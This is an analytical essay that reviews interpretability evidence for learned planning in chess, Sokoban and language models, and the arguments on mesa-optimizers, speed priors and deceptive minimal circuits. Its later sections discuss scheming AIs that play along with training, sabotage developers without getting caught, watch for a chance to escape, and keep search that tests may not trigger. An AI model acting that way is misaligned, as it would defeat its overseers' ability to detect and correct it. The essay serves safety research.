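Researchers look for future moves in a network by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict them from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. The probe might also have learned to solve the problem itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the activity of a network with random parameters.

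Interventions test whether the network uses the information. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. They can also set a connection to zero (ablation) or add a pattern of activity that pushes the network towards a particular plan (steering). If the network's choice changes as expected, the activity or connection they changed probably contributed to the choice.

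Another test is to give the network extra computation before it acts. This may improve an unfinished plan but should do little for a stored response.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network with the program's tree search switched off. Nobody built look-ahead into this network, although its training data came from searches guided by an earlier network. It processes each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could alter the activity for one square at a time.

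The study used positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. From 900,000 puzzles, it kept those in which Leela gave every correct move by the player a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each of them at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, so the results apply better to this special kind of position than to chess in general.

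For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move for a reason the smaller network mostly missed. They then patched activity from the altered position into the original one. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would turn a 50% probability into 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, would have lowered that 50% only to about 37%.

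One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters. These results strongly support the view that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

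Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the same network's look-ahead further, to the fifth move counting both players' moves and, weakly, to the seventh, which is the player's fourth. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting information about a later move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other.

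This is some evidence that Leela compares alternatives, because the later consequences of one line affect how likely Leela is to choose it over another. But two learned patterns competing for the same output could produce a similar result, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When a heuristic overrides look-ahead

Look-ahead can find the right move even when the network ends up playing a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed activity from Leela's intermediate layers directly to its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. In some puzzles, Leela favored the correct move partway through the network but switched to another in later layers. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such "forgotten"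 puzzles.

The network still represented the later moves in these puzzles. A probe identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of who was winning was better for the player after the correct move than after the move it chose. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move.

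Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety in the late layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a more general collection, the same steering also let it solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So at least part of the effect seems to come from making the network play more aggressively, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from restoring an answer it had already found.

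The researchers also found that in the forgotten puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so Leela's preference for safety conflicted with the training target. This preference is still weak evidence that Leela has an objective of its own, because no experiment shows that Leela searches for safe positions. It could be a heuristic that works in most games.

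In Hardwick's experiment, deliberate responses could hide an old habit. Leela shows the reverse in these puzzles. Its moves follow a heuristic while look-ahead still runs inside the network, so someone who judged it only by those moves could wrongly conclude that it had no look-ahead.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks on the game in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Their DRC architecture keeps a memory for each square of the maze and updates it several times before every move. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times each. The design allows for planning, but it contains no planning procedure or model of the game, and the network learns from rewards.

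In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict where the player would walk and which way each box would move. The predictions for every square, plotted together, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target.

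To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity that meant "never" to squares on the short route and marked only the first step of the long one, so the network had to work out the rest. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, for each layer the researchers altered.

| Route altered | Activity added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
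|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore influence behaviour, at least in these simple levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar interventions on standard difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction about half the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not immediately trap the box. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one.

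The network revises its plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that it does not search in the usual sense of comparing plans. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the levels where the network needed more thinking time were not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

A year later, an overlapping team examined the connections inside the same network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe roughly this process:

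1. The network marks possible first steps next to boxes and final steps next to targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, mostly in straight lines, until they meet or reach an obstacle.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and one took over within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the competing directions, both routes stayed active. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a network holds alternatives and selects between them. But the selection depends largely on which route connects to the target first, so the network can choose without calculating a value for each complete plan. That would explain why the earlier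 attempt to find such values failed.

### An objective of its own

The 2025 paper also presents the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. The researchers argue that activity along a path works like a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network favours the stronger path. This value differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because path activity does not reflect a route's length. The network usually takes shorter routes only because they tend to connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two.

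This supports a weak form of the third claim. The network seems to represent something that guides its planning and is not identical to the reward. But it still pushes boxes onto targets, as its developers wanted, and the researchers call the difference benign. The missing step cost could come from a shortcut in how the network computes a good route rather than from a separate goal. Stronger evidence would be a network that kept planning competently towards an outcome its training had never rewarded.

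### Rhymes chosen in advance

A similar question is whether a language model, which writes one token at a time, chooses a rhyme before it writes a line of poetry or only when it nears the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, one line of a poem ended with "grab it". Before writing the next line, the model already represented words that would rhyme, and it then wrote towards "rabbit".

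A follow-up, *What's the plan?* (2026), describes that study as qualitative and uses simpler methods that work on many models. Steering a model's activity could change the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question. The paper also reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. These results make it less likely that the rhyme finding was peculiar to one model or method.

These studies support the claim that language models represent a future word and prepare for it. Several rhyming words may be active at once, but that does not show that the model predicts how each line would turn out and picks the best. The studies also provide little evidence about objectives, since choosing a rhyme is part of the ordinary task of continuing a poem well. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) add that the explanations of Haiku hold only for the prompts analysed, whereas an explanation based on a network's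 connections applies to every input.

### Planning during longer training

Most of this work examines networks only after training, so it cannot show whether planning grows or fades during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps in the game, up to 50 million. Copies with clearer internal plans also gained more from five extra steps of thinking time, which suggests that the plans and this benefit developed together. However, the comparison covers only the first fifth of the 250-million-step training run.

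Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a network for 2 billion steps and measured how many more levels it solved with eight extra thinking steps than with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the network had learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels.

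The decline could also have a simpler cause. The network failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 23.4% after 2 billion. If extra time had turned the same proportion of failures into successes at both points, its benefit would have shrunk by more than half, even if the network planned in the same way. The network still planned at the end of this training, since that is the version whose internal plans Taufeeque and colleagues altered.

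The network also learned to take extra time to plan. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, and the plan improved faster during these detours than at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early detours. Training preserved this behaviour even though each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and discounting made a reward that arrived six steps later worth only 83% as much.

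Planning may have lasted partly because memorizing solutions was impractical. The network had 1.29 million parameters and trained on 900,000 different levels, so it could hardly have stored a solution to each. The networks that lost in-context learning had far fewer answers to store. The setup also suits planning unusually well, because Sokoban's rules never change and the architecture has a place to represent every square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another architecture and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

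Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of extra time throughout training, but they analysed the mechanism only in finished networks. It is therefore unclear whether the network compared more or fewer routes at 200 million steps than at 2 billion. The chess studies likewise examined finished networks, so they cannot show whether Leela's preference for safety developed alongside its look-ahead or gradually came to override it.

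## Arguments about efficiency pressure and mesa-optimizers

Whether further training would strengthen or remove an internal search is still mostly a matter of argument. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point and introduced the term "mesa-optimization". It distinguishes the base objective, which training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which a trained network uses to choose among its options. In one example, every door in the training mazes is red. A network rewarded for reaching doors could learn to look for doors or for red things, and its developers could not tell which until it encountered a blue door.

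### Variety, program length and running time

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a network that searches. The first is that search copes well with variety. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but in a varied environment training would have to find heuristics for every situation in advance. A network that searches only has to find a good action for the situation it is in. They put this in a toy model:

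optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. N is the number of situations, x is the optimization the network itself does in each one, and f(x) is the part of P that training uses to build this ability. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 20 bits to build.

| Situations | Without search | With 10 bits of search |
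|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.8 |

With these numbers, search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 20 situations. But the model assumes that each situation requires completely different behaviour. If a thousand mazes fall into ten types and one heuristic solves each type, N is effectively ten and search is no longer worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Networks have since reached grandmaster level without a built-in search, and although Leela's network looks ahead, nobody has shown that it runs a tree search. Chess positions apparently have more in common than the toy model assumes.

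The second reason is compression. A procedure for finding answers can be much shorter than a list of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Suppose every route through a maze has 100 left-or-right turns, so storing it takes 100 bits, and a program that reads out stored routes takes another 200. A program that can search any maze takes 2,000 bits. Following a stored route takes 100 steps, while searching takes 5,000. If each step costs λ bits, the total cost of a program is:

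cost = length + λ × steps per maze

| Mazes | Length with stored routes | Length with search | Stored routes cost less if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,000 | any value |
| 100 | 10,200 | 2,000 | above 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 100,200 | 2,000 | above 20 |

When steps aren't penalized, search scores better than storing routes if there are more than 18 mazes, or if there is a single maze whose route has more than 1,800 turns. This is why Hubinger and colleagues suggest that strong pressure for short programs could produce a general maze-solver from training on one long maze. When steps are heavily penalized, storing routes found during training scores better. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a speed penalty to disfavour them.

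They list several other conditions, all of them hypotheses without experiments behind them:

| Condition | Expected effect on mesa-optimizers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that lasts between steps | Favours | The network has longer to compute |
| A larger or more flexible network | Favours | It can represent more algorithms, including search |
| People in the environment or the data | Favours | Predicting people who plan may require planning |
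| Narrow tasks | Disfavours | A few heuristics are enough |
| Search that programmers build in | Disfavours | Less is left for the network to do |
| Search that helps only when complete | Disfavours | Training moves by small improvements and may never reach it |

Leela is some evidence against relying on the fifth condition. Its network learned to look ahead even though the program around it already searches.

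### The argument from practice

These conditions concern whether a mesa-optimizer appears in the first place. The research on practice suggests an argument about what happens to one afterwards:

1. Training presents the same kinds of problem again and again.
2. Searching for an answer each time has a cost that training reduces.
3. The network can learn a shortcut that gives the same answers.
4. Training will therefore replace the search with the shortcut.

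The first premise holds for a network that only ever classifies the same kinds of picture. It is much weaker for a general assistant, whose users keep bringing new problems. A rare problem may not recur often enough to justify storing its answer, and a stored answer becomes wrong when the correct answer changes. Even if most of the training data were repetitive, the rest would still favor keeping a general method, provided that losing it noticeably raised the training loss.

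Variety may even spread a general method that starts out rare. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of reinforcement learning in which some reasoning is explicitly about how to get reward. However unlikely this reasoning was at the start, it dominated by the end if the training environments were varied enough. The variety needed was roughly a power of the initial rarity. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests this might happen because reasoning about reward transfers what a network learns in one context to another. But it adds that motives specific to each context may make good strategies easier to find. The model is simplified, and it concerns written or internal reasoning about reward, which need not involve comparing candidates.

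Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers could keep tasks narrow by building many specialized systems instead of one general one. This would make the first premise true by design, but developers would lose much of what they want from general systems.

The third premise fails completely for some problems. No list of tricks solves a randomly generated maze, and language models that imitated written solutions to cryptarithms did not learn to solve new ones. More often, a partial shortcut exists. A network could learn which few options are worth considering but still compare them, as a tree search does when a good policy network guides it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) similarly argues that a key use of past data, in learning generally, is to reduce the time a system needs to find solutions to new tasks. On that view, practice shortens search, but there is no particular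 reason to expect search to disappear, which is closer to the efficiency account than to withdrawal.

Whether a shortened search still counts as search depends on the definition. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best. People solving a hard problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen, so he would call their reasoning "not very search-like". John Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. A practised problem-solver could therefore stop searching in Vendrov's sense while still searching in Wentworth's. Wentworth's sense seems more important for safety, because a system that can plan for almost any goal could pursue a bad one competently even if it considers few candidates. *Searching for Search* says that researchers do not yet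 know what "search" is.

### The price of computation inside a network

The second premise is the hardest to apply to neural networks from people. A standard transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether its layers are comparing plans or doing nothing useful. Removing a search from a network of fixed size therefore saves no time, and ordinary training does not reward it.

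Vendrov argues that search still has a disadvantage, because it uses computation and memory that could go to a better set of heuristics. He pictures training as choosing parameters for a computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications per step and a little memory. He says programmers overlook this disadvantage because they like short programs and usually have computing time to spare. As an extreme example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order is very short, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. He sees little sign that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to make up for such inefficiency.

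This is a good reply to the compression argument, but it only works where serial steps are scarce. A large network with spare layers loses nothing by using them for search. The limit on serial steps has also loosened since 2022, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can search over far more than 50 steps. Developers can penalize long written reasoning, but length penalties don't restrict the computation within each token.

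An explicit penalty doesn't guarantee that search will disappear either. The Sokoban network kept planning, and even took detours to do so, although every step reduced its reward.

In-context learning faded without any speed penalty, because stored answers gave a slightly lower loss. The argument from practice could therefore do without its second premise and rest on the claim that training replaces search whenever a shortcut is more accurate. That version is better supported, but it implies that training removes search only where search makes mistakes that a stored answer avoids. Even then, training has to move the network from one method to the other in small steps. The mice that had learned harder mazes kept using their old solution on an easy one, and training may likewise put little pressure on a network to change if its search already works nearly perfectly.

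### Minimal circuits

If ordinary training penalizes computation too weakly, developers could increase the penalty. The theoretical question is whether the fastest possible solution to a problem could contain a dangerous optimizer. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, conjectured that it could not. He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a program with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. Such a program might stop predicting well when circumstances change.

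His intuition is that a daemon uses more gates than the task needs. It has to work out whether to predict well, and since the answer during training is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave out that step and just predict. The smaller circuit would then be unable to decide against predicting well. This is much like practice making deliberation unnecessary. The intuition is hard to prove because a smaller circuit might exist even if nobody could show how to build it. The daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part.

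Hubinger and colleagues made a related conjecture in 2019, that no minimal circuit can be a mesa-optimizer. Three months later, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the fastest solution could be deceptive after all. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some sets of tasks ask for learning, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples".
2. With enough tasks of this kind, the fastest single circuit for all of them may train a new model on each set of examples, as engineers do.
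3. The fastest way to find a model that works is not the same as finding the fastest model. A quick search will probably settle on models that are simple to specify.
4. If one of those models is deceptive, the circuit that finds it and runs it will behave deceptively too.

The circuit has no wasted gates, but the penalty did not require it to search for models without wasted gates. Hubinger calls this a failure to pass the guarantee on to the models the circuit finds.

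A commenter objected to the second step, arguing that people train image-recognition models because they cannot write down a direct solution. If one exists, it would run faster than learning a solution from scratch, so a minimal circuit would contain the finished heuristics, perhaps with a few gates to identify the task. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. He would be surprised, for example, if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a table would not work for an unlimited set of problems, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning.

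Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception. It shows that if a set of tasks has a deceptive minimal circuit, then one combined task has one too. The conclusion therefore depends on whether such a set exists, which Hubinger's examples make plausible but don't prove. Vendrov rejects this assumption for ordinary networks and tasks, but notes that he is asking about the usual case and Hubinger about the worst case. Both could be right, since the fastest solution to most tasks might be a collection of heuristics, while the fastest solution to a sufficiently varied set might still learn or search.

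### Speed priors

Actual training never searches for minimal circuits, but it could favor fast solutions. Researchers call this preference among programs a speed prior because it exists before any data arrive. Hubinger (2022) sets out arguments on both sides in *Musings on the Speed Prior*.

The main argument for penalizing computation time is that a deceptive model has more to compute. Like any other model, it has to work out how to do the task, but it also has to work out that doing the task serves its hidden goal. A strong enough penalty might eliminate the second step. One difficulty is that a model can store the conclusion "do the task well" and then only has to look it up, so the penalty barely affects it after the first time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* repeats another difficulty, that if a model runs its own learning process, the preference for speed may not carry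 over to what that process learns.

Favouring speed also hurts generalization. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines a model of perfect spheres bouncing in a box, where during training most spheres hit only their close neighbours. With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs to check for collisions. A program that checks only ten fixed neighbours for each sphere has about 5,000 pairs to check, so it runs about a hundred times faster, but it misses collisions once the spheres mix. An extreme preference for speed produces a lookup table that fails on anything new. More varied training would help with the spheres, but it also makes search attractive.

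Hubinger also cites evidence that the smallest model able to fit its training data exactly tends to generalize badly. A commenter replied that those experiments varied the network's width, which hardly affects its speed, and Hubinger notes that developers can make networks considerably shallower or deeper without losing performance. The distinction between width and depth matters a lot for internal search, because looking several moves ahead seems to need many operations in sequence. Reducing depth could limit search with a modest loss in performance, unless the network can write down its intermediate steps and read them back.

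Hubinger doubts that a speed prior could solve the problem alone, though he thinks moving in that direction would probably make systems safer. But according to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his later views, models biased towards using less computation would not perform well enough to compete.

### How much would scheming slow a model down?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to quantify the extra reasoning done by a schemer, which he defines as a model that does well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

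A schemer has to decide to play along with training and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. It may also sabotage its developers' work, which takes more thought because it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith supposes that a network can do fewer than 10,000 operations in sequence for each input and that deciding to play along takes at least ten. Deciding would then use about 0.1% of the computation. But a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can select one that is simple to represent. He estimates that this saves at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

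Comparing the two savings requires a weight for parameters relative to computation, like λ in the maze example. Saving 0.0001% of the parameters could in principle matter more than saving 0.1% of the computation if training favored small parameter counts strongly enough, though Carlsmith sees no reason why it should. He also acknowledges that the estimate may not hold for a network that does the extra reasoning in parallel with its main work or remembers the result. The larger problem is slack, meaning that training may not be precise enough to respond to a difference of 0.1%, which could be outweighed by the effect of a decision such as when to stop training. The pressure for speed pushes in a reassuring direction, but nobody knows whether it is strong enough to have any effect.

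In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions that something like practice could remove a bad goal. A schemer might store the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid working it out each time. Once the stored conclusion produced good behaviour directly, gradient descent might entrench it and remove the goal that had led to it. The schemer would find it harder to store an answer to whether it has a chance to escape, because that depends on the situation. Carlsmith also considers whether a model with habits and tastes suited to the task would outperform one that reasons its way to the task from a distant goal, as someone who loves laying bricks might outdo someone who does it only for the pay. This is close to the argument from practice, and he gives it little weight.

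### Goals that outlast search

If the argument from practice is right and a network stops searching, its old objective could still shape what it does. A network that learned to search for red things, and then practised on thousands of mazes, might end up with a simple tendency to turn towards red. A stored response can keep serving a purpose without representing it, as shown by the overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

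The optimizer may also help to train the heuristics that replace it. In reinforcement learning, a network's choices determine what it experiences, so while it searches for red things, its heuristics learn from journeys towards red things. The cortex in Ashby's model likewise learns whatever response the basal ganglia produce most often. Vendrov doubts that AlphaZero's policy network searches, but he suspects that it might fail in similar ways in new situations because developers trained it to imitate the results of a search.

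The reply is that training still rewards the base objective, whatever the network's own search optimizes for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the principle that a pattern of thought lasts if it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. A habit of turning towards red would disappear if it led away from doors often enough. But where red things and doors always coincide, as in the original mazes, the habit and the search get the same reward, so training corrects neither.

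A speed penalty could make this mismatch worse. Hubinger and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword", because an optimizer can save time by pursuing something that usually goes along with the base objective instead of working out what serves that objective. In their example from evolution, a child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. The penalty might therefore leave the search in place and give it a cruder goal.

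Still, losing the search would limit the damage a bad goal can do. A network that merely turns towards red will get stuck at a locked gate, while one that plans may find a way round it. Vendrov tentatively thinks that, at the same level of ability, search is more likely than simpler forms of control to fail catastrophically in new situations.

Search may also return in those situations. Practice frees a person's control areas for other tasks but leaves them intact. If a network behaves the same way, it will use heuristics on familiar problems and search only on unfamiliar ones, where training has done least to check its objective. Tests that resemble the training data would then trigger only the heuristics and fail to detect the optimizer. Networks can lose a flexible method entirely, as the fading of in-context learning shows, but that happened mostly in networks trained on a single task.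 A broadly trained system that still needs to solve new problems is more likely to keep its ability to search.

### Differences between brains and networks

People benefit from practice largely because their capacity for control is limited. A typist who no longer has to think about the keys can think about the sentence. A neural network usually has no second task that needs the layers a search occupies, because each input gets its own run through all of them. A network's depth and size do limit how much it can do for one input, but freeing capacity helps only if the network can use it for something else on that same input. The brain is also slow at serial steps and has a lot of storage, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes it as heavily favouring speed for this reason. Practice in people may therefore show what happens under much stronger pressure for speed than ordinary training applies.

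The brain also has partly separate circuits that learn at different speeds and from different signals. In the models of practice, a fast learner trains a slow one and stays intact after handing over control, so it can take over again when the rule changes. In a typical network, one learning rule adjusts all the parameters, and learning a new strategy may destroy an old one, as in the two-layer network that lost in-context learning. The analogy may therefore overstate how easily search disappears in a large system and how well a small one would keep its flexibility.

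Another difference is that people keep learning as they act, so a habit that has stopped working can weaken, and a new routine can become automatic at any age. Most networks' parameters stop changing once developers release them. A released network can use what is in its context, but if it still searches at that point, further use will not turn that search into habit.

Finally, evolution supplied much of the brain's general structure, including the frontoparietal network, before practice began, whereas a mesa-optimizer would have to arise during the same training that is supposed to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that DNA is far too small to list the brain's connections, which puts pressure on the genome to specify compact, general methods. Gradient descent is not limited in this way because it sets each parameter directly. A commenter on Vendrov's post thinks this bottleneck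 matters less than people suppose, because search is so useful that successful animals would have needed it anyway. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Pope, adds that each animal learns a huge amount in its lifetime and passes on almost none of it through evolution, while AI developers keep what training has learned. A newborn brain therefore has to rely on general methods, while a trained network already has many answers stored in its billions of parameters when it is put to use.
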